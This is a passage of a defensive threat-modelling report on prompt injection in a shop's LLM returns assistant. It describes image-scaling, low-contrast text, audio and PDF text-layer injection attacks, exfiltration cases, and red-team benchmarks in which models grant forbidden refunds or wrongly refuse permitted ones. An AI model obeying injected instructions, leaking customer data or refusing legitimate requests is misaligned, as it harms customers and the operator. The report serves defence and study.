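# Threat modelling for language-model applications that accept untrusted images, audio and documents

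## The basics: threat models, system prompts and prompt injection

A threat model describes what a system must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what its designers assume. Software teams write threat models to find weaknesses while a design is still easy to change, and to record the risks they have decided to accept. The practice is much older than language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which produce text by predicting how a sequence continues. Many applications now feed these models photographs, voice recordings and PDF files from strangers. This creates a problem that older software rarely had, because a model may act on a sentence in a photograph as though the application's owner had written it.

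### Four questions and a small vocabulary

In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen security and privacy practitioners reduce the work to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The answer to the first is usually a diagram, and the answer to the second is a list of threats. The team then decides whether to remove, reduce or accept each threat, and finally checks its work. Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, leaves "enough" out of the last question in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). For the applications in this report, the wording with "enough" is more accurate, because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

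An ordinary house can illustrate the remaining terms. An asset is something the owner values and wants to protect. Aragon's *Threat Modeling* lists jewellery, electronics, important documents and photos. An adversary is anyone who might go after an asset, such as a burglar or a former lodger. A capability is something the adversary can do. The burglar can try the doors and break a window, while the lodger, who kept a key, can walk in. An assumption is something the owner treats as true without checking it every day, such as that the neighbour with the spare key lends it to nobody. If that assumption is false, even a good lock gives little protection. A trust boundary is a point where people or things pass from a less trusted place to a more trusted one, such as the front door, since anyone past it can open the drawers.

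An adversary's capability and the likelihood that they will act are separate judgements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital-rights group, gives the example of a mobile phone provider, which holds all of a customer's phone records and so has the capability to use them against that customer. EFF reserves the word "risk" for the likelihood that the provider will do so. The neighbour with the key belongs in the threat model even if the owner decides not to worry about her.

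Professional threat models use the same parts at a larger scale. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi diagrammed a medical assistant as five entities (including users), seven processes, four data stores and thirty-three data flows. They examined every flow that crossed a trust boundary and generally left out whatever lay inside one, so a misplaced boundary would have caused them to miss threats. They also listed their assumptions. They left tampering with the model's training data to the contract with its supplier, ruled out any further training of their own, set aside the danger of people relying too heavily on the model, and assumed that its outputs were trustworthy. Because they wrote that last assumption down, readers can see that it conflicts with their own list of threats, which includes prompt injection as an attack on the integrity of the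 model's output.

### The returns assistant

From here on, the example is an invented online shop with an assistant that handles returns. The shop is the operator, the organisation that builds and runs the application. A different company, the developer, trained the language model that the application uses.

Customers send the assistant typed messages, voice messages, receipts and photos of damaged goods. The shop's software also gives it delivery photos fetched from the courier's site. An operator sets a model's task and rules in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation. The shop's system prompt allows refunds of up to $100 without staff approval and forbids disclosing other customers' data. The model has three tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output requests them. One looks up orders, one issues refunds and one sends email. Security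 engineers often call the surrounding software the harness.

The people with a stake in this arrangement include the customer in the conversation, other customers whose names and addresses are in the order records, staff who approve the larger refunds, the courier's drivers who take the delivery photos, and whoever maintains the courier's site. Any of them could be a victim, and several could be attackers.

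As described, the $100 limit is a sentence in the system prompt. A refund tool that rejected larger amounts in ordinary code would be a much firmer safeguard, and the shop's threat model ought to state which of the two is in place.

### What the model receives in one call

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches a photo. The harness assembles a single input for the model, and the request that carries it is a call. The input typically contains:

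- the system prompt;
- descriptions of the three tools, with the details each one needs;
- the earlier messages in the conversation;
- the customer's new message;
- the photo.

If the model's output contains a request for an order look-up, the harness runs it, fetches the courier's delivery photo and calls the model again with everything from the first call plus the order record and the photo. The model usually keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends everything each time, including the system prompt. The customer sees only part of this input. The rest (the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved records) is the hidden context.

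Each part has a role label, such as system, user, assistant or tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the intended meanings: user text comes from outside and needs a response, assistant text is the model's own earlier output, and tool text is information to use but never obey. Developers also train models to rank the roles. OpenAI (2025), for example, publishes levels of authority in which higher-level instructions override lower-level ones.

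The model works on numbers, so software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each integer. Special tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text mark where one role ends and the next begins.

In a common design for handling images, software cuts the picture into small squares, and a neural network called an encoder turns them into vectors of the same length as those that represent words. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 24 × 24 = 576 squares and up to 576 image tokens. For audio, software slices the recording into short stretches, measures the strength of each frequency in each slice, and passes the result to an encoder, which also outputs vectors. (Some applications transcribe speech or extract a document's text before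 the call, so the model receives ordinary text tokens.) The image or audio vectors enter the sequence where the customer attached the file. The model then applies the same operations to every position, whether it came from a written rule about refunds or from part of an image.

### Why instructions and data do not separate

Older software had a version of this problem. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and in an SQL injection an attacker types text into a web form that the database then executes as a command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by keeping the command separate from user-supplied values, so the database cannot interpret a value as a command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sees a similar flaw in language-model applications, which give the model data and instructions through one channel.

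Prompt injection resembles SQL injection as a flaw, but the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns web developers against the comparison for this reason. Engineers can enforce a database's distinction between commands and values, but a language model only predicts the next token in a sequence, and the available defences try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that a complete fix may never come. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a component with privileges that a less privileged party can steer into misusing them, and he advises operators to limit what the model can do.

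Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reached much the same view in 2023 after testing the popular remedy of putting quotation-style marks around untrusted text. He bypassed it without tampering with the marks (*Prompt injection*, collected posts, 2025).

These arguments rest on how the models work, whereas Ye and colleagues took measurements. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. For the model's own reasoning, the classifier gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85% with the correct labels and 83% with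 no labels. When the whole conversation was placed inside the user label, the reasoning role still got 85% and the user role got 2%, so the style of the text outweighed its label. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak secrets, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

The labels and the training behind them do have some effect. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injected commands in a web page, the attacks succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Injected text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%. A shop that tried a few well-known attacks on its assistant could easily see them all fail and wrongly conclude that the assistant resists prompt injection.

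All of those experiments used text. The simplest demonstration with images, which Willison recounts, dates from October 2023, when Riley Goodside gave GPT-4 what looked like a blank white square. The square contained instructions in off-white lettering, and the model followed them, claiming not to know what was written in the image and then advertising a shop's sale. The problem can also occur in speech with no attacker. In 2025 an OpenAI employee acknowledged that one of the company's audio models, when told to read a question aloud, would often speak the answer instead. These single cases on superseded models show that the problem extends beyond typed text, but not how often it happens today.

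### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Writers on the subject often confuse two terms, which are easiest to tell apart by asking who attacks and who is harmed.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's or operator's rules. The attacker is the user, who typically wants output the model would otherwise refuse to produce. The harm falls on people affected by the use of that output, or on the reputation of the companies involved.

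Prompt injection is content that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. In direct injection, the user supplies the content. For example, a customer might get the returns assistant to treat $400 as a permitted refund, and the shop loses the money. In indirect injection, the content arrives in outside material, and its author may never speak to the assistant. NIST points out that the victim is then often the user. For example, someone who can alter the courier's site might put written instructions in a delivery photo, so that when a customer asks where her parcel is, the assistant emails her address to a stranger.

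Whether an injection in an image or document is direct or indirect depends on whether the user is the attacker. If a customer writes instructions on paper and uploads a photograph of them, the injection is direct, even though he typed nothing. If another customer uploads in good faith a receipt in which a dishonest seller has planted instructions, the injection is indirect. Both files come through the same upload button and carry the same user label.

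Sources use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. NIST classes jailbreaks as one type of direct prompting attack. Willison reserves "prompt injection" for cases where an application joins trusted and untrusted text, though he grants that the terms overlap, since operators put many of their safety rules in the system prompt. He worries that buyers will confuse products that detect jailbreaks with products that protect against prompt injection. A filter trained on known jailbreaks looks for requests for dangerous material, so it may miss an injected instruction to find a file and forward it, which looks like office work.

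### A poor threat model

Suppose the shop's developers write down the following and move on: "Users may send malicious images; the system prompt is fixed." It is better than nothing, since it names one way in and states one assumption. It also leaves most of the work undone:

1. By what route does each photo, receipt, voice message and delivery photo reach the model, and what does the harness do to it on the way?
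2. What is the shop protecting, and what exactly would count as a violation? "Malicious" could mean a $400 refund, a leaked address or a rude reply.
3. Who is the adversary? The sentence mentions only users, but the courier's site supplies images too, and customers pass on documents that other people made.
4. How much does the adversary know about the model and the system prompt, and how many attempts can he make?
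5. What does "fixed" mean? It might mean that nobody can alter the text of the system prompt, or that the model will follow that text when a photo contradicts it, and the first does not guarantee the second.
6. Does the text in fact stay the same from one call to the next, and which people or programs can change it?
7. How would the shop find out that it was wrong, and what would it then change?

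## Mapping how images, audio and documents reach the model

A data-flow map shows the route each photo, receipt and voice message takes to the model, which the shop's one-sentence threat model left out. The map has one row for each route, or channel. Each row records who can write to the channel, what transforms the content on the way, which role label the content ends up under, and what the model's output can trigger.

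### Drawing the map

The requests that the harness sends to the model are a better starting point for the map than a list of the application's upload buttons, because they also contain content that no customer uploaded. A team runs a few typical conversations, saves the complete request for every call, and traces each piece of text or media to its source. If the team cannot trace a piece, it still adds the piece to the map and marks the source as unknown.

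The definition of prompt injection in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, a widely used industry checklist, is a reason to begin by mapping how files reach the model. According to Respan's summary of that definition, the input need not come from a user, make sense to a human reader or appear in the interface. One file can also reach the model through several channels. Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, points out that software may extract a picture's file name, camera data and description and send them to the model along with the pixels. Someone who controls any one of those fields can insert an instruction without changing the picture itself.

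Often, more people can write to a channel than send files through it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an "external-content adversary", who controls material that an application may later retrieve or summarise, such as web pages, PDFs, emails or support tickets. Photographs widen the group further. In an example from NVIDIA, a model received a picture of a person wearing a T-shirt with a line of code on it, and responded by generating the program. Whoever printed the shirt had in effect written to that channel. Similarly, a customer's photo of a broken lamp includes any text visible on the box and on the letter lying next to it.

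Each row's entry for what the output can trigger must list every tool available until the conversation ends, because earlier content is resent and a photo that arrives in the second call is still there in the fifth. The entry must also include the displayed reply. In 2023 Johann Rehberger uploaded a picture whose text led GPT-4 to put a summary of the conversation into the web address of an image, as Willison (2023) recounts in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. When the chat window tried to load that image, it sent the summary to Rehberger's server. The attack worked without an email tool because the chat window loaded images from any address.

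The team then marks where each route crosses a trust boundary. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, offer a list to compare with. They work at the security company Neural Trust and propose a single filter through which all of an application's traffic passes. They put boundaries between that filter and:

- the end user;
- the application's backend;
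- the model or its provider;
- the data stores from which the application retrieves documents;
- the isolated environments where tools run;
- streaming connections, where the filter may have to stop a reply halfway.

They also class tool outputs as untrusted inputs. By that rule the courier's photo comes from outside a boundary, even though the shop's own software fetches it.

The list needs two additions for an application that accepts media. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues assume that encryption protects the channels. Encryption stops strangers from altering the delivery photo between the courier's server and the shop's, but it doesn't verify who made the photo. The list also has no boundary where software converts content from one form to another. If a filter approves a customer's original upload, the model may still receive a different picture after resizing.

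### Resizing and cropping

A phone photo may measure 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and many applications shrink it before passing it on. Each pixel of the small picture is computed from a few pixels of the large one. The simplest method, when reducing width and height to a quarter, keeps one pixel in sixteen. Other methods take weighted averages, in which some pixels count for much more than others. Anyone who knows which pixels count can set their values so that the small picture shows something the large one does not.

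In the main documented case, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits made pictures containing instructions that became legible only after the pictures were shrunk (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025). The pictures worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Genspark assistant and several other products. The most damaging demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, with a connector to other services whose default settings approved every tool call. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI showed no preview. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, showed the picture at full size, so even a careful user would not have seen the instructions.

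The engineers first had to identify each product's shrinking method, using test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles. A defender can run the same test on their own application, and should repeat it after changing an image library, since libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits published demonstrations but no success rates, and the products may have changed since August 2025. A Black Hat Europe talk on the work, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the concern to audio transformations and other preprocessing.

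To see how the model's copy differs from the upload, the team saves the picture after the last resize and inspects it. If the model's provider resizes pictures where the shop can't inspect them, the shop can send only pictures that are already small enough. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload dimensions and not shrinking pictures at all. It also recommends showing the user a preview of what the model receives if the application must transform a picture, and advises against relying on a supposedly safer shrinking method. For the returns assistant, a preview would help an honest customer who is passing on someone else's picture. It would not stop a customer who made the picture himself, and a delivery photo has no uploader to check a preview.

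Cropping can mislead staff in a similar way. If the staff screen shows a square thumbnail and the model receives the whole photo, the model receives text near the edge that staff don't see. If the harness crops before the call, the model may never receive the part of the photo that shows the damage. The staff screen should therefore load the saved copy of what the harness sent.

### Text recognition

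Riley Goodside's October 2023 image, a white square with off-white text, is still the simplest example of a person and a model getting different content from one file. Daniel Feldman tried a similar trick with an image of a résumé, according to Willison. That is closer to what a business would encounter.

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts pictures of text into characters. Its plain output drops colour, size and position, so a faint line at the foot of a receipt may look as important as the total. The application should store the recognised text so that staff can compare it with the picture and trace the source of any line they cannot find there.

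Many models process the pixels directly, so there is no recognised text to store. A team can still run OCR separately to flag attacks, but it only detects text. *多模態注入* (Eric, 2026), a post on the same Taiwanese forum, separates four things often grouped together as image injection: clearly legible text, low-contrast text, messages hidden in the file's data, and pixel changes optimised against a particular model. Raising the contrast exposes low-contrast text but reveals nothing in an optimised image, which may contain no text. NVIDIA's researchers have also explored image injections that need no hidden text.

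The damage can also be hard to spot in the answer. Vivian describes a 2025 study in which Clusmann and colleagues printed small instructions on medical scans, some in black on black to imitate a radiology display. In her example, the model still named the type of scan and the organ correctly but reported no disease. A doctor who checked only the scan type and organ would have found the answer reliable.

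### Speech

The map must record whether the application transcribes voice messages or sends the model the audio itself, because the two need different checks. Models increasingly take audio directly because transcription loses acoustic detail and adds delay, according to *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

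When audio is transcribed first, the model receives only the transcript, so the team can keep the transcript and check it against the recording. The usual problem is that a plain transcript does not show who spoke. If a television is on near the customer, a sentence from an advertisement can end up in the middle of her complaint.

When an application sends audio directly to the model, there is no transcript to keep. Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who could alter a recording but could neither see nor change the user's own request. On 13 models, recordings with alterations disguised as slight reverberation caused the intended misbehaviour in an average of 79–96% of attempts, depending on the type of misbehaviour, even with requests that the attackers had not prepared for. The team then tested three commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft with recordings that had worked on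 models running on the team's own machines. The agents made unauthorised tool calls in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. The attack requires access to the internals of the target or a closely related model, and the commercial figures come from recordings selected because they had already worked once.

A separate transcription of such a file would probably contain only the original speech, so it would be a poor check. Asking the model to review its own answer did little better, catching 28% of the attacks and raising false alarms on 4% of clean recordings.

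An attacker may be able to reach the model through the microphone, without access to any file. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, treat the user's voice as the only trusted source and everything else the microphone picks up as an untrusted channel. They mixed hidden commands into ordinary requests and tested 11 audio-capable agents. Some commands were ultrasonic or sounded like noise, while others were audible but in a foreign language or too fast for the listener to follow. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 69% of the time on average. The agents made these tool calls in a simulated environment, and the researchers caution that a real deployment might not carry out the same actions. They also repeated selected attacks on a commercial smartphone with human volunteers, some of whom had difficulty noticing or understanding the commands.

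One proposed check splits a recording into separate tracks and compares the speakers. It detected up to 96% of attacks, but raised more false alarms when several people were talking, as they are in many customers' voice messages. Even without such a detector, a shop can list "anyone within earshot" in its map of how audio reaches the model.

### Video

The returns assistant does not accept video, though customers will want to send it, for example to show a washing machine rattling. Video models usually process only a sample of the frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-minute video at 30 frames a second, from which the software takes 16 of the 3,600 frames at even intervals. The samples are about eight seconds apart, so a four-second insert can fall entirely between two of them.

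In this case the person sees something that the model never receives. Cao and colleagues inserted four-second clips of violence, crime or pornography into 200 ordinary videos and asked five open models for descriptions. The models failed to mention the inserted material in 91–100% of cases, depending on the category. Frame sampling was only part of the cause, because the omission rate was still 76–98% when the material appeared in a corner of every frame. Software often merges neighbouring image tokens to save space, for example from a 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7, and small details fade. The image encoder on its own also recognised harmful clips more often than the full model did, so some of the information reached the model but was left out of the answer. All five models are from about 2024, and newer ones may sample more densely.

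These results matter most where an application uses a model to screen video before people watch it. An attacker could also show the model content that people miss, because few viewers would notice a single frame lasting a thirtieth of a second, and even spacing makes the sampled positions predictable. Reviewers can find both problems by comparing the video with a sheet that shows every sampled frame and its timestamp.

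### A PDF's text layer and its rendered page

A PDF stores text as objects with a font, a colour and a position, and a viewer draws the page from them. Many applications extract the characters without drawing the page, so white text on a white background, or text underneath a picture, reaches the model as ordinary text. Some extractors also return comments, form fields and attached files.

For the shop, the more expensive problem is a text layer that doesn't match the page. Scanning software often puts invisible text behind the scanned image so that people can search the document, and anyone with an editor can change that text. A receipt could show $40 to staff while its text layer contains $400. If a scan has no text layer, the extractor returns an empty string and the model has to answer from that.

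Vivian argues that confirming the model can summarise an uploaded PDF is not enough. She would also ask whether the application uses the text layer, the page image or both, which one prevails when they conflict, and whether the user can see what the model received. To check a particular file for conflicts, the shop can render each page as an image, run OCR on it and compare the result with the extracted text. OCR makes mistakes, so the comparison will produce some false alarms, but on a receipt the team mainly needs the amounts, dates and order number to match.

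### Planting a harmless code

None of these checks shows whether a particular piece of content reached the model. Eric tested that by putting a harmless public code at the top of an event poster and looking for it in the model's answer. He ran the poster 20 times on Gemma 4, a small open model, in four versions: clean, with an injected instruction in legible print, with the same instruction in faint print, and with the instruction in accompanying text. The model repeated the code in all 20 runs and never followed the instruction.

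The code rules out a broken upload as the reason the attacks failed. Without it, a shop whose image upload had silently stopped working would have got the same reassuring result of zero successful attacks. Eric also points out that this result proves little. The instruction failed as ordinary text too, so the test cannot show whether images are safer than text. The code was at the top of the poster and the faint instruction was below it, so the model may never have read the faint lines. A tester should therefore put a code in the same place and lettering as the suspect text.

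For each file, Eric would keep a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), the transcript or extracted text, the version of the extraction software and the request actually sent. The shop can use these records to reconstruct a disputed refund.

### How trust labels get lost

Ordinary engineering often removes the markers that show where content came from. For instance, some model interfaces have accepted only text in the tool role, so a harness that fetches a delivery photo has to attach it to a user message, under the same label as the customer's own words. At least one published experiment with untrusted images did this. OpenAI's rules give attached media no authority by default, but they help little once the harness has turned the attachment into plain text. If the harness runs OCR on the photo and pastes the result into the conversation, nothing shows that the text came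 from a sign on somebody's porch and not from the customer.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases where one component accepts another's output without checking it. Schwarz writes that developers commonly assume text from OCR or speech recognition is neutral and handle it much like a user's prompt. He recommends treating converted content as untrusted until somebody explicitly reclassifies it. He tested only text, so his argument about images and audio is based on system design and other people's experiments.

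Hashemi Natanzi and Tang apply the same principle to all media. They say an instruction in an image should gain no authority because a program turned it into text, and that table cells, captions, metadata fields and transcripts should keep their record of origin and trust label after conversion. Documents should also keep these labels when software splits them up, indexes them for search, retrieves them and summarises them. They note that current search databases often carry little information about trust. They present all of this as an open research problem and do not claim to have a tested method.

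Labels are most easily lost in summaries. Suppose the model describes a delivery photo and the harness saves the description in the order record. When another call retrieves that record a month later, text that came from a courier's website looks like the shop's own data. A sensible rule is to give anything derived from several sources the label of the least trusted one.

Labels in the model's input have an uncertain effect, since Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can outweigh its role label. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also worry about labels that are "merely decorative". They recommend having the harness enforce labels in ordinary code, on the principle that untrusted language should never directly authorise an external action. For example, the harness can refuse to send an email to an address that appeared only in a courier's photo. The rule has to be fairly specific, because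 nearly every returns conversation includes a customer's photo, and a harness that blocked refunds whenever untrusted media was present would block almost every refund.

### The map for the returns assistant

Suppose the shop's engineers save a week of requests and trace them. They find that the harness shrinks photos, extracts the text layer of PDF receipts, transcribes voice messages and attaches delivery photos to user messages. It also makes all three tools available in every call.

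| Channel | Who can write to it | What transforms it | Role | What the output can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | The customer, or anyone using the customer's account | Nothing | User | Look-ups, refunds, emails and the displayed reply |
| Photo of damaged goods | The customer, whoever made the picture, and the author of any text in the shot | The harness shrinks it, and the provider may shrink it again | User | The same, including a refund for goods that are not broken |
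| PDF receipt | The customer, the seller and anyone who edited the file | The harness extracts the text layer and drops the layout | User, as plain text | The same, including a refund of an amount that the page does not show |
| Voice message | The customer and anyone within earshot | Software transcribes it without naming speakers | User, as plain text | The same, including a request that the customer never made |
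| File names and photo metadata | Anyone who handled the file | The harness copies them into the message | User, as plain text | The same |
| Order record | Staff, and customers through fields such as delivery notes | The look-up tool selects the fields | Tool | The same |
| **Courier's delivery photo** | **The driver, anyone with a sign near the door, and anyone who can change the courier's site** | **The harness downloads and shrinks it** | **User, although a tool fetched it** | **The same, with the customer's address already in the conversation** |
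| Earlier replies and saved case notes | Indirectly, everyone above | The model summarises, and the harness saves and resends | Assistant, or tool when a look-up returns them | The same |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The shop's developers and anyone else who can edit them | The harness assembles them | System | The same |

The last column barely changes from row to row, because the shop has not limited any tool according to what is in the conversation.

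The delivery photo is easy to miss because it has no upload button, it appears only from the second call onwards, and the customer who triggers the download may never see it. An engineer who sorted the saved requests by role would count it among the customer's uploads.

It is also the row the shop cannot complete from its own code. Someone has to ask the courier who can upload a photo, who can replace one afterwards, and whether the site checks either. Until the courier answers, that entry should also include "unknown".

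## Naming the assets and stating when each is violated

The data-flow map shows how a delivery photo reaches the shop's model and which tools the model can then use, but not which outcomes would hurt anyone. The threat model also needs a list of assets and, for each one, an event that counts as a violation and that someone could find in the logs.

### Turning a noun into an event

Published threat models often list their assets as nouns. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues' list includes tools, knowledge bases, user data, credentials, security policies, logs and rate limits. Their security goals are more definite, such as preventing tool actions that break policy. Designers of a filter meant for every application can hardly be more specific, because they don't know any particular application's policy. The shop knows its own policy, so it can write "the refund tool paid more than $100 on an order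 with no staff approval on record". Two engineers reading the same log would agree on whether that had happened, but they could disagree about whether someone had "misused the tools".

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for simulated attacks on AI agents, divides customer-service risks into six categories, each tied to behaviour that a tester can verify. Financial fraud includes accepting a return after the deadline, inflating an amount or bypassing a threshold. In cross-customer abuse, someone logged in as one customer gets the agent to cancel or refund another's order. Hostile emails to a real customer in professional language and invented policy, such as a 90-day refund window that does not exist, are two more categories, and they are easy to overlook because they do not show up in the accounts.

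The returns assistant has five assets, two of which need splitting: system-prompt integrity and policy compliance. In the table, an asset's owner is the party whose interest is at stake and who can therefore say what counts as a violation.

| Asset | Owner | Violating event | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt integrity: text | The shop | The system prompt in a saved request differs from what the shop approved | The shop, and every customer served before someone notices |
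| System-prompt integrity: precedence | The shop | The text is intact, but the model follows a photo, message or document that contradicts it | The shop, or the customer if someone else made the file |
| Confidentiality of hidden context | The shop | An item on the shop's list of confidential details appears in a reply or an email | The shop, and anyone whose details were in it |
| Policy compliance: usage rules | The developer | The assistant produces something the developer forbids, such as a threatening email | The recipient, then the shop and the developer |
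| Policy compliance: business rules | The shop | The assistant grants, promises or states something the shop's written rules forbid | The shop, and customers who relied on a false promise |
| Integrity of actions | The shop and the customer whose order it is | A tool pays, changes or sends something without approval from a person entitled to give it | The shop for a refund, the customer for a cancelled order |
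| User data | The person the data describes | Personal information reaches someone with no business with that order | That person first, then the shop |

One incident can appear in several rows. If text in a photo leads the model to issue a $400 refund, the incident violates precedence, the business rules and the integrity of actions. The rows are separate because each of these assets can be violated without the others, and each needs a different fix.

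### Text integrity and instruction precedence

Text integrity means that the system prompt contains only what the operator put there. Instruction precedence means that the model follows the system prompt when lower-ranked content conflicts with it. Suppose a customer photographs his broken lamp beside a printed notice that gives a higher refund limit than the system prompt does. The harness sends the system prompt exactly as the shop wrote it, but the model requests a $400 refund, which is over the prompt's limit, and the refund tool pays because it has no limit of its own. This violates instruction precedence but not text integrity, so an engineer who looked for tampering would find the prompt identical to the approved copy and might close the case.

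The reverse can happen just as easily. A contractor tidying up the prompt accidentally changes the $100 in the rule to $1,000. The model follows the new sentence and disregards every photo that contradicts it, so precedence holds, but the shop loses money on each expensive return. Comparing the prompt with the approved copy would reveal the mistake immediately, but testing the assistant with hostile photos never would.

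Even careful guidance blurs the difference between changing the system prompt and weakening its influence on the model. OWASP's risk-list entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns of prompt injections "which can alter the system prompt". An instruction in a photo leaves the prompt unchanged but adds content later in the same input, and the damage comes from how the model weighs that content against the prompt. A team that took the warning literally might lock down the file that holds its prompt and believe it had dealt with injection.

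Some losses leave both properties intact. The shop's prompt lets staff approve refunds above $100, so a customer may falsely write that a manager approved $400 by phone. If the model believes him, it correctly applies the shop's rule to a false claim. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker built around such lies. Its simulated airline passengers claimed to have bought insurance or said that the airline had cancelled the flight, and withheld facts that would have led to a refusal. A photo can also mislead without containing any text, for instance if it shows somebody else's broken lamp. If the shop wants a refund based on the manager story to count as a rule violation, it has to specify in its prompt where valid approvals are recorded. A refund tool that checks for that record would work better, since it would not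 depend on whether the model believed the customer.

### The developer's rules and the shop's rules

"Policy" can mean the model developer's usage rules or the operator's business rules. The usage rules apply to every application built on the model and typically forbid such things as harassment or help with weapons, so an email threatening a customer breaks them even if the operator asked for it. The business rules, such as the $100 limit or a deadline for returns, apply to one shop. Refunding a coat that someone has worn all winter breaks these rules but not the developer's.

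Safeguards against harmful content give little protection against breaches of company policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a second model to check an agent's actions against company policy, explains that most safeguards for language models look for harmful content, whereas company rules concern what the customer and the agent said and did before an action. "Your refund is on its way" is harmless, but it can break a rule if the customer never identified the order. Agents also carry out requests they should refuse and fail to carry out requests they should accept.

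*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well current models follow business rules when customers are dishonest. It simulates a retailer with a written policy, a database and 33 tools, and includes 17 stories in which a customer wants something the policy explicitly forbids. In one, the customer wants the value of a return put on a new gift card and sent to an outside email address without the required approval. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played the customer, with a persona and a set of escalating tactics to use when the agent resisted, including urgency, claims of authority and claims that an earlier agent had agreed. It never saw the policy, the system prompt or the tools. Substituting different names, orders and amounts turned the 17 stories into 153 attacks.

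Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate, at 28%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 36%. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Large 3 failed in 42–48% of the attacks. When the simulated customer had the same goal but no prescribed story or tactics, the rates were only 12–29%. A shop that tested its assistant with blunt requests for forbidden refunds would therefore underestimate how often it fails.

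In a second version, the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate errand, such as naming someone to collect an order, and then began the attack in the same conversation. The average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. Length alone does not seem to explain the rise, since attacks of similar length without the errand did not produce it in the two models the researchers checked. Sending the whole policy again just before the attack, so that the rule was unaltered and recent in the input, did not lower the combined failure rate of the two models they tried it on (50% without the reminder, 51% with it).

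These percentages overstate the number of forbidden actions, because a conversation also counts as a failure if it ends with the wrong records in the database. Once the simulated customer runs out of tactics, it asks for something the policy allows, and an agent that refuses that too has failed. Nakash and colleagues count only attacks that obtain the forbidden action. Suppose the returns assistant refuses a $400 refund and then also refuses the $60 that the customer is owed. Hashemi Rad and colleagues would record a failure, while Nakash and colleagues would record a successful defence. Either definition is reasonable, but a shop should count the two kinds of event separately, because a combined total would not show whether it is losing money to cheats or annoying honest customers.

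A rule that depends on one clear step may be easier for a model to follow. Nakash and colleagues built an attacker that had the airline's full policy, and it got GPT-4o to take the forbidden action in 70% of attempts. In their retail tests, where the rule was to authenticate the customer before doing anything sensitive, the same attacker succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o but 32% against Qwen2.5-70B. The tasks also differed in other ways, and these models are now old.

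The definition of a violating event may have to refer to the whole conversation. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) contains 150 attacks on a simulated bank's agent, some of which depend on something the caller said earlier. A transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but not after he has admitted that the money belongs to someone else. The returns assistant could be attacked in the same way. A customer mentions that he dropped the lamp himself, accepts the refusal, and ten minutes later asks again about a lamp that "arrived broken", which looks like a valid request to anyone who reads only that message.

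Pai and Xian tested four agents on 107 of these attacks and held back the rest. The agents resisted 49.5–64.5% of them. The researchers ran each attack once and had a small model judge the transcripts, so the ranking of the agents means little. Their annotations of the attacks are more useful to the shop. Each annotation lists the evidence the agent could observe, the prohibited actions, the correct way to end the conversation and the latest point at which stepping in would still prevent the harm. For a refund, that point is the tool call, because nothing the assistant says afterwards brings the money back.

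### Actions and personal data

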